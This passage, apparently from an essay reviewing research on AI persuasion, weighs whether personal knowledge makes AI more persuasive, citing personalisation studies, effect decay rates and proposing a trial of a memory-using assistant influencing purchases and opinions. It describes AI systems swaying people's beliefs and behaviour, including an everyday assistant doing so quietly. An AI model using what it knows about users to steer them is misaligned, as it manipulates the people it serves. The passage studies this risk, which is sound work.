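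There are good reasons to doubt that these changes will make personal knowledge decisive. Giving GPT-4 more facts about a person did not make it more persuasive, and the three ways of personalising conversations produced similarly small gains in studies of models ranging from small open ones to some of the strongest available in 2025. Meanwhile, AI persuasion without tailoring has kept improving, and a sender can benefit from this without knowing anything about the audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

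Fading also limits how much small gains from repeated conversations can add up. In the British study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the advantage from personal knowledge fades at the same rate, with 40% surviving each month, one conversation a month would bring that advantage to about 0.7 points, where it would level off. More frequent conversations would raise that limit. But the participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI.

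That doubt applies less to an assistant that people already consult daily about work, health or money, because it can influence them without starting a political discussion. A trial of this influence would run for months and randomize whether the same assistant may use what it remembers about a person when it recommends a product or gives an opinion. It would also have to record what people buy and do, since trust and ratings can change while behaviour stays the same.
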